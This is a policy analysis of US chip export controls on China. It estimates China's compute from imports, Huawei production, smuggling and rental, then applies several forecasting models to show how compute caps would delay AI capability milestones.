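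| Ban, no smuggling | none | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of all American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30A sales, conservative | 26% of Nvidia's | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30A sales, baseline | 45% of Nvidia's | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Sales by all American chip companies | 45% of all American output | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

All these ratios compare the new chips each country would acquire in one year. They leave out chips bought earlier and chips rented abroad. The American lead in installed chips was much smaller than 31 times. IFP itself cites an estimate of about five times, and Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% imply about seven.

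The figure of 31 is also fragile, because its denominator is small and uncertain. Adding 4% smuggling cuts it by nearly two-thirds. Epoch AI's more recent estimates put 2026 output at 23 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. Using them with IFP's other assumptions lowers the advantage under a complete ban from 31 to about 21. In the conservative scenario, the advantage falls only from 4.0 to 3.8, because American chips make up most of what China obtains. The model is therefore a more reliable guide to the effect of sales than to the size of the lead without them.

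Suppose the United States started 2026 with a total of 14.4 million H100 equivalents and China with 2 million, in line with Epoch AI's shares. With the updated output figures, a year under a complete ban would raise the American lead from about 7 times China's compute to about 13 times. In the conservative scenario for B30A sales, the lead would fall to about 4.5 times. President Trump declined to allow the B30A and approved the H200 instead.

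### Huawei's output and its memory

Chinese chip production is hard to estimate because most published figures come from models of factory capacity. In December 2025, McGuire took 400,000 Huawei chips as his central assumption for 2025 and 1 million for 2026. He also tested a case he considered very aggressive, with 800,000 in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Epoch AI put output at 800,000 in 2025, the same as McGuire's aggressive case, and 1.5 million in 2026, in an analysis updated in September 2026.

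McGuire's broader conclusion still held after the revision because Nvidia's output is so large. He calculated that even in the aggressive case, Huawei would make about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates just under 4%, and at most 6%.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, nominally has enough capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and in its baseline forecast Huawei needs at most 20,000. But CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei has worked around the shortage. The last column is calculated from the chips' peak speeds.

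| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Fewer than one in six of these chips use Chinese HBM. IFP had reached a similar figure, calculating that China's 2026 HBM production would be enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. The two calculations aren't independent, though, because both use SemiAnalysis figures for CXMT.

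Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei can get from that supply. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. More memory alone would then no longer be enough to close it. Huawei would also need faster chips, which are difficult to make with SMIC's older manufacturing process.

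The range widens a lot after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times China's total compute at the start of 2026.

### Diverted and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the total, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and they considered rates from 10% to 80%. They combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells.

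The median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000. About half the difference comes from a higher chip count, and the rest from assuming that more of the chips were recent Blackwell models, each worth more than two H100s. One new case can also shift such estimates considerably. When prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

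Rented capacity is the largest item in ChinaTalk's total. It is also the least certain, because cloud companies don't publish how much of their compute Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk added up known projects in South-East Asia and elsewhere, allowed for undiscovered ones, and got a little over 1 million H100 equivalents. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending data abroad prevents Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs. A reader disputes this with good reason, since chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre during training, and the distance to the developer's office hardly matters. The reader considers China's restrictions on exporting user data a more likely obstacle.

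A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies suggests that rental was growing quickly. The bank predicted that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $53,000 each, that would pay for 830,000 to 1.2 million B300s, or about 2 to 3 million H100 equivalents at 8 bits. This estimate is very rough, because some of the money would go on other equipment and some of the lost customers might not be Chinese.

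Nvidia said the rule would not affect its total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If so, supply is inelastic, and compute that Chinese companies can't rent will go to their competitors. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

### What became of the H200 licences

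The January 2026 policy limits N as well as P, because it caps a seller's shipments to China and Macau at half of its American shipments. This volume condition would have ruled out a scenario McGuire analysed a month earlier, in which Nvidia sent China 3 million H200s in 2026. Nvidia would first have had to sell 6 million to American customers, and it sold only about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds worldwide in 2025.

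In practice, the Chinese government imposed a tighter limit. Nvidia had planned to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By May, American officials had approved ten Chinese buyers, apparently for up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had delivered none and that the companies had held back after guidance from their government. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they might be allowed to import H200s for training, but probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and that they should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

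By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to unnamed sources quoted by CNA. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that these sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of the company's revenue.

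The revenue and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. At $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 60,000 H200s, a tenth of the number said to be in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters, or may not have recorded the sales yet. Until that is clear, a forecaster should count only the chips known to have crossed the border, which probably number in the tens of thousands.

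Something similar had happened in August 2025. After American officials agreed to license the H20 again, the Chinese government told companies to stop buying it, which left the fate of about 700,000 promised chips uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. An American licence therefore sets only an upper limit on legal imports, and actual imports have been far below that limit twice in a row.

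### Whether sales replace Chinese chips or add to them

Supporters of H200 sales argued that they would slow China's own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the reasoning among American officials: Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since the 2022 controls, and a supply of good but not leading American chips would weaken that effort. The effect on total compute depends on how much domestic production each import displaces:

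net addition = imported compute × (1 − displaced share)

Chip sales leave China's total compute nearly unchanged and keep China dependent on American suppliers if the displaced share is close to 1, but nearly all the compute sold adds to the total if the share is close to 0.

IFP argues that it is close to 0, and that sales would "add to China's total compute, not substitute for domestic production". Huawei lacks the memory to meet domestic demand, so it would still sell every chip it could make. The Chinese government can also guarantee that Huawei has customers by requiring companies to buy domestic chips. McGuire agrees, and adds that 3 million H200s would have given China more compute in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

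A more optimistic view of Chinese industry weakens this argument. The consultancy Futurum reports in *Escape Velocity* that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, and it expects China to become self-sufficient in them in 2027 or 2028. If Huawei could soon make as many chips as customers wanted, each imported H200 might well mean one fewer sale for Huawei. But Huawei achieved much of that growth with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the growth isn't good evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone.

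The Chinese government evidently believes that imports could displace domestic chips. It discussed making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, and then kept most of the H200s out. IFP had thought that restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or reduced in scope, and McGuire had said the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But more than a year later, officials were still withholding approval for large imports, even though companies were paying three times the earlier price for H200 servers.

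IFP's position is stronger for forecasts of the next year or two. Huawei's output depends on memory that it can't get, and losing some customers wouldn't change that. Displacement is more plausible over five years or more, because Huawei and CXMT need revenue to expand and customers to help improve their software. Even then, the Chinese government could replace the lost revenue with subsidies.

### How the total moves

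The table starts from ChinaTalk's total of 2.84 million H100 equivalents and changes one item at a time. It counts 600,000 H200s as 600,000 H100 equivalents, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

| Item | Change | Effect (millions) | New total (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | The 1.5 million H20s had been H200s | +1.27 | 4.11 | +45% |
| Legal imports | Buyers had spent the same money on H200s instead of H20s | +0.23 | 3.07 | +8% |
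| Legal imports | The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong enter China | +0.60 | 3.44 | +21% |
| Legal imports | 3 million permitted graphics cards arrive, each as fast as an H20 | +0.45 | 3.29 | +16% |
| Domestic chips | Huawei adds its estimated 2026 output | +0.88 | 3.72 | +31% |
| Domestic chips | Huawei adds only the chips with Chinese HBM | +0.12 | 2.96 | +4% |
| Diverted chips | Epoch AI's median replaces ChinaTalk's | +0.21 | 3.05 | +7% |
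| Diverted chips | Epoch AI's upper estimate replaces ChinaTalk's median | +1.15 | 3.99 | +40% |
| Rented chips | Chinese companies lose half their rented capacity | −0.51 | 2.33 | −18% |
| Rented chips | Chinese companies lose all of it | −1.03 | 1.82 | −36% |
| Retired chips | Every A100 and A800 goes out of use | −0.10 | 2.74 | −4% |

The first two rows describe the same relaxation of the cap. It would have added 45% to China's compute if the number of chips was the limit, but only 8% if money was. If the assumed speed of the graphics cards is right, the order would add about as much compute as all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's estimate, even though none of its chips exceeds the thresholds.

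Any of these totals also has to be compared with the world's total, which is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone is larger than the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even if China's compute grew by 31% in a year, as in the row for Huawei's full output, its share of the world's total could therefore fall by more than a third.

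## Forecasting capability when compute growth slows

China's share of the world's compute could fall even while its own total grows. Forecasting how that would affect its AI models requires an equation that links compute to capability. Whitfill and colleagues derived one for time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. They were concerned with companies such as OpenAI, which may be unable to keep increasing their compute as fast, but a cap on chip performance can also slow a developer's compute growth.

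### From compute to time horizon

The first equation makes time horizon depend on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train the model and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gives the same result with half as many operations, A doubles. F can be any smooth function at this stage.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

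The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. A developer that ran the same number of experiments every year would still improve its algorithms, but by a smaller percentage each time. To improve them by a steady percentage, it has to keep adding compute. After an adjustment period of some months, this gives:

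growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues then note that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that compute for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate. They estimated this growth for OpenAI from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips it used and what it paid for them.

If both grew at constant rates, F has to be a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the total, the result is:

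growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, so the horizon should grow at about 0.89 times the rate of compute. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a common estimate for training runs, the horizon would double every 5.8 to 6.8 months. That is close to the observed seven months, which is mildly encouraging because neither estimate was fitted to that trend.

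### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, since a developer trains these with much the same algorithms. They measured horizons for Meta's Llama 3.1 models on tasks from METR, the research organisation that introduced the horizon measure, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred horizons for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models from scores on other benchmarks.

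They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, the common slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger models with less data per parameter. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss, R² rose to 0.949.

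The result supports a power law over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it comes from only two model families, and the researchers don't consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. At the estimated values, better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth in horizons, and comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show whether more experiments would improve the algorithms.

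### The projected slowdown at OpenAI

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. On that path, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

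The longer delay at 80% follows from the timing. Models reach a given task length at 50% reliability first, while compute is still growing quickly, and at 80% only later, when more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow period. If growth falls to a share s of its old rate at time S, a milestone that the trend puts at a later time T arrives late by:

delay = (T − S) × (1 ÷ s − 1)

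The forecast therefore depends heavily on when compute growth slows. If OpenAI spent more than its September 2025 plans called for and compute growth held up until 2030, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive on time. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute growth can continue to 2030 and that the most likely causes of an interruption are social, such as a change in investor sentiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, noting limited evidence on whether energy, chip production and investment can keep pace.

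The shape of F matters at least as much. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues fit a curve with diminishing returns to the same Llama and Qwen data. R² rises only from 0.949 to 0.972, but the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. If returns do diminish, the published delays are too short. Thirty data points are too few to determine which curve is right, so the published delays are better read as a scenario than as a central estimate.

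### One-time cuts and slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues do not apply their equation to export controls. The calculations that follow do, and they do not appear in the paper.

A level effect is a one-time cut in the amount of compute, after which growth continues at the old rate. Suppose a developer's compute falls by a factor of k and then grows g-fold a year, as before. It reaches every later level of compute behind schedule by the time it takes to grow k-fold:

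delay = ln k ÷ ln g years

With k = 4 and g = 4, the delay is one year for every milestone once algorithms have adjusted to the cut. Right after the cut, the developer is about six months behind, because it has lost training compute but still has all its existing algorithms. The other six months build up as it runs fewer experiments than it otherwise would have.

A growth effect is a lasting cut in the rate at which compute grows. Slowing growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the number of compute doublings per year, so the horizon takes about fourteen months to double instead of seven. The delay keeps growing for as long as the restriction lasts.

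| Change in compute | Delay to a milestone due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold cut, then fourfold growth as before | 1.0 year | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |
| Growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Fourfold cut and growth at twofold a year | 3.0 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |

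The same cut in compute causes a longer delay when compute is growing slowly. A developer would need 18 months to make up a fourfold cut if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, compared with 12 months if it grew fourfold.

Losing access to a fixed stock of chips lowers the level of compute but not its growth rate. If Chinese companies lost all their rented foreign capacity, their total compute would fall by about 36%, which would set them back about four months at fourfold annual growth. The American condition that limits a seller's shipments to China to half its domestic shipments has the same kind of effect, because the limit rises with American sales. A performance threshold would too, if officials raised it in step with the best chips.

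A fixed performance threshold slows the growth of a buyer's compute. If the performance of the best chips rises by 62% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia, then fourfold annual growth in compute combines 1.62-fold growth from faster chips with about 2.5-fold growth from everything else, mainly larger numbers of chips. A buyer limited to one permitted chip loses the growth from faster chips, which lowers its logarithmic growth rate by about 35%. A milestone four years away would arrive about two years late. With Epoch AI's slower estimate of 36% a year for chip performance, the delay would be about one year. Both figures assume that the buyer can't compensate by buying extra chips or using better domestic ones.

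Controls on memory and chipmaking tools can also slow compute growth by limiting how fast domestic factories expand. If Huawei's estimated 2026 output were China's only new supply, the country's compute would grow by 31% in a year. At that pace, the equation implies that horizons would take nearly three years to double. An absolute ceiling on total compute would be stricter still. Horizons would then rise only through better algorithms, and their percentage growth rate would fall.

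A large stockpile of chips delays either effect. If a company bought two years' worth before a rule came into force, its compute may keep growing at the old rate for most of that time and then slow abruptly.

### Faster progress since 2024

Horizons have recently grown faster than the seven-month trend. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, *AI Futures Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the recent doubling time at about four months. He suggests that companies began putting much more compute into reinforcement learning in 2024. They can't keep increasing that compute at the same pace once it makes up most of their training compute, so he leans towards expecting a return to the older trend. He considers it plausible, though unlikely, that progress has begun to accelerate for good.

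At fourfold compute growth, the equation accounts for about 60% of the four-month trend, and the effect of a cap depends on what explains the rest. If the rest comes from a shift in how developers use their compute, a cap won't affect that part while the shift lasts. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from four months to only about 5.7, and a fourfold cut in compute would delay progress by seven months. But if horizons have become more responsive to compute, the original delay formula still holds, and the same cut would delay progress by twelve months.

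A developer under a cap can also shift compute from experiments to training. In their appendix on diminishing returns, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of research compute and experiments use the rest. Doubling training's share would reduce the compute for experiments by just 11%. By their equations, this would shorten a delay by about two and a half months, though a developer can't double the share many times.

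### Researchers as a second input

Whitfill and colleagues extend the basic model by adding researchers. They use an estimate that labour contributes about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress at OpenAI and compute one-third, and they assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because compute still determines the size of training runs and staff grows much more slowly than compute.

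AI systems that do research could grow in number far faster than human staff. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, labour has a smaller role, at 12% to 35% of research input, but AI takes over a growing fraction f of research tasks. Human researchers move to the remaining tasks, so the labour on each rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). If AI does 75% of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. Better software and more compute both raise f, and a higher f speeds up software progress.

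Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In his model, the median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. He calls his parameters educated guesses, and the model is hard to check against the past because AI did little research before 2025.

Kwa's equations allow a rough estimate of a cap's effect, though he doesn't simulate one. With every parameter in the middle of its range, 99% automation takes about seven years from the start of 2026. A fourfold cut in compute at the start adds about two years. Halving the growth of compute roughly doubles the original seven years, to 14. Compute therefore still matters in this model, even with automation. The fourfold cut causes a longer delay than in Whitfill and colleagues' model, mainly because Kwa expects compute growth to slow to about twofold a year, and at that rate a fourfold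 loss takes two years to make up.

The picture changes if software can improve itself without more hardware. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, progress accelerates after AI research is fully automated only if the returns to software research exceed 1, meaning that better software yields further improvements faster than they become harder to find. In the extended version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, with compute fixed and automated labour growing in proportion to A, the corresponding condition is:

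labour share × (λ ÷ β) > 1

At the values they cite, the left side is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so progress from software alone would slow. Even if research needed no compute, the result would be 0.95, just below the threshold. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar median by another method. In its central case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last if only the AI's judgement about research improves. But in 38% of its simulations, the doublings get faster.

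In those cases a cap on compute growth would do little once the process began, because progress would no longer depend on new chips. The compute each developer already had would matter much more. A developer that started a few months late could also fall far behind in capability, because the leader would already be accelerating.

### Gan's model of restraint

In the models so far, sustained progress depends on compute continuing to grow. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model in which a developer can cover the whole distance with the chips it already has. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies whether the United States and China could agree to pause AI development and verify that the other complies. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 between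 those points, at this speed:

speed = research productivity at the current capability × (research compute)^ε

The exponent ε is the research elasticity, which Gan sets at one half, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months. Research productivity rises tenfold during the takeoff period because better models help with research. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

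The companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for what happens when a developer uses less compute for research. With compute lower by a factor of k throughout, the takeoff period lasts T months, where:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √k × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

Halving research compute lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.1. The same equation gives 26.6 months for a fourfold cut. If compute growth halves instead, the period lasts 22.5 months, and with no compute growth it would still end after about 32 months. Neither paper reports these last three figures.

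Gan also models a rival that starts six months behind the leader. The rival advances through its own research, which depends on compute, and by learning from the leader through diffusion, which closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops, the rival takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

In Gan's model, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, so hardware restrictions have a limited effect. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases the time to catch up from 12 months to 13.3. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, which would require a 44% cut in compute, increases it from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion increases it from 12 to 14.9. Gan doesn't report the effect of cutting the follower's compute to a quarter, which would increase the time to a little under 16 months.

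These figures depend on assumptions that Gan describes as illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the diffusion share follows from them. They also imply that the follower's own research achieves only as much as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute, although China's actual share of hardware is much larger. The model also assumes that diffusion requires no compute, but a developer usually needs chips to train a model with a method it has copied. In that case, a cap would slow diffusion as well as the follower's own research, and its effect would be larger than Gan's figures suggest.

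Compute growth also affects how long a pause could last. If both countries stop improving their models but continue to install chips, a government that cheats later has more compute to cheat with. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. In Gan's main example, detecting a secret programme in time becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 11 months if compute doubles every three months. Limiting hardware growth would make a pause easier to maintain, even if it did little to slow a follower in an open race.

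### Scenarios with a compute-poor rival

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, places China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* attributes this lag mainly to compute. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%. The gap between the countries' leading AI projects is smaller than this fivefold difference because American chips are divided among many companies. In the scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national project, with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%.

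The two leading projects therefore differ in compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2. At fourfold annual growth, the delay formula gives a lag of 3.5 to 6 months, almost exactly the lag in the scenario. The match is partly luck, because in the scenario China also tries to steal algorithms and finished models, but it still shows how much the forecast depends on pooling compute. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, according to the same article, and Google had about 15%. By the formula, a factor of 15 would put DeepSeek almost two years behind, far more than the observed lag of leading Chinese models.

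The project also estimates that American controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. For a developer limited by money, that is a 1.6-fold cut in compute, or a delay of about four months.

Critics of the scenario pointed to China's large supply of researchers. The AI Futures Project replies that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter. It estimates that even a thousandfold increase in research talent would speed up progress only 25 times, because researchers would run short of compute for experiments. But if returns to talent diminish at a steady rate, the same figures imply that four times the talent could make research up to 1.9 times as fast, which is too large an effect to dismiss. The project argues more convincingly that China may not have such an advantage at all, because the United States recruits from the whole world.

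The AI Futures Project's case for chip controls also depends on when AI takes over AI research. The project expected this in 2027 or 2028, before China could make enough chips of its own. If enforcement stayed mediocre, China might produce significant numbers of chips in the early 2030s, and the project accepts that an intelligence explosion in that decade would leave China in a strong position. Eight months after *AI 2027*, the project moved its model's median date for a superhuman coder to about the end of 2031. About one year of the change came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about another year came from including experimental compute, which the older model had left out. By the project's reasoning, the later date weakens the advantage that chip controls give the United States, unless enforcement improves.

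AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* predicts progress that does not depend on growth in training compute. It assumes no increase after AI becomes a superhuman coder, so slower growth in the supply of chips for training would not change its dates. Existing compute would still affect progress because research experiments need it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will spend 35% of its compute on these experiments in 2027, and a rival with fewer chips would run fewer of them.

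Anthropic, the American AI company, presents two scenarios for 2028 in which export controls are central. It says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Because Anthropic competes with those laboratories and argues for tighter controls, its scenarios are more reliable as a guide to its policy preferences than as an estimate of the controls' effect.

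AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary of the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up. The delay formula supports this while the declared projects are advancing, since a project with 1% of their compute would be more than three years behind if compute grew fourfold a year. But the plan includes a five-year pause, and a secret project that kept adding chips could close a gap of that size before the pause ended. Inspectors would therefore have to keep the hidden stock of chips small and stop it from growing.

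### The same cut in each model

The table shows the delays from applying two changes to each model that allows a calculation. Only the 1.3-month delay appears in the papers; the others are calculated from the models' equations.

| Model | Time to the milestone without a cap | Delay from a fourfold cut | Delay from halving compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 18 months, chosen to match Gan's takeoff period | 12 months | 18 months |
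| METR | About 7 years, to 99% automation | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Gan, one developer | 18 months, to the end of the takeoff period | 8.6 months | 4.5 months |
| Gan, follower | 12 months, to catch a leader that has stopped | Just under 4 months | 1.3 months |

The first and third rows are fairly close for the fourfold cut but differ by a factor of four for slower growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume that ideas keep getting harder to find, so a developer needs ever more compute to maintain its pace. In Gan's model, the developer has a fixed amount of progress to make and gets better at research along the way, so it can finish without many new chips. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research soon has reason to prefer Gan's approach for that period, and should worry less about how fast a rival's compute is growing than about how much the rival already has. For progress before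 then, the evidence from 2019 to 2025 favours Whitfill and colleagues' model, although that model fits the acceleration since 2024 less well.

These forecasts are also less independent than they look. Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, and Gan takes the length of the takeoff period and the follower's lag from the same group. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection of each region's share of AI compute, draws heavily on the compute forecast made for *AI 2027*. If several of them put a compute-poor rival about six months behind, that may reflect one group's judgement more than separate evidence.

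## Whether better algorithms replace missing compute

Developers can get more out of the same chips by improving their algorithms and data, so a capped developer might manage without the missing compute. This objection applies to every forecast in the previous section. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, about half of the one-year delay from a fourfold cut in compute comes from running fewer experiments, and the rest from smaller training runs.

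A capped developer could shorten the delay in three ways. It could invent more efficient methods itself, but that takes experiments. It could copy methods that other companies have published, which would recover most of the six months lost to missing experiments. Or it could use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. That could also recover some of the time lost to smaller training runs, because a distilled model needs less training to reach a given level of performance.

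### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024 would take 10^24 in 2026. The measure usually includes gains from better training data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

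capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used one training recipe for each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

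e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result is sensitive to small changes in k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 0.20 and a fourfold reduction a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and a twentyfold reduction. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty on cluster sizes, estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. This measure is more relevant to a follower. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median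 score and almost 60-fold on a weighted average.

The individual slopes behind those two figures ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. Readers of the *Catch-Up* post objected that some of the starting models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used compute wastefully, which made later models look efficient. They also suspected developers of tuning newer models to the benchmarks. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 lowered the average from 57 to 44 but didn't change the median. One critic then made a forecast for the following year that implied a 13-fold reduction, so the two sides disagreed less than it had seemed.

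Older estimates are lower. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that required compute fell threefold a year, using data on pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that estimate and two others, all with halving times of six to eight months. An Epoch AI researcher reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guesses that the reduction is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

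The last column of the table shows how long a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would have to wait to match a model the leader has already built. It equals ln 4 ÷ ln(annual reduction), converted to months.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual reduction in compute | Wait with a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 15 months |
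| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The models with the best algorithms and data | 9-fold | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 7 months |
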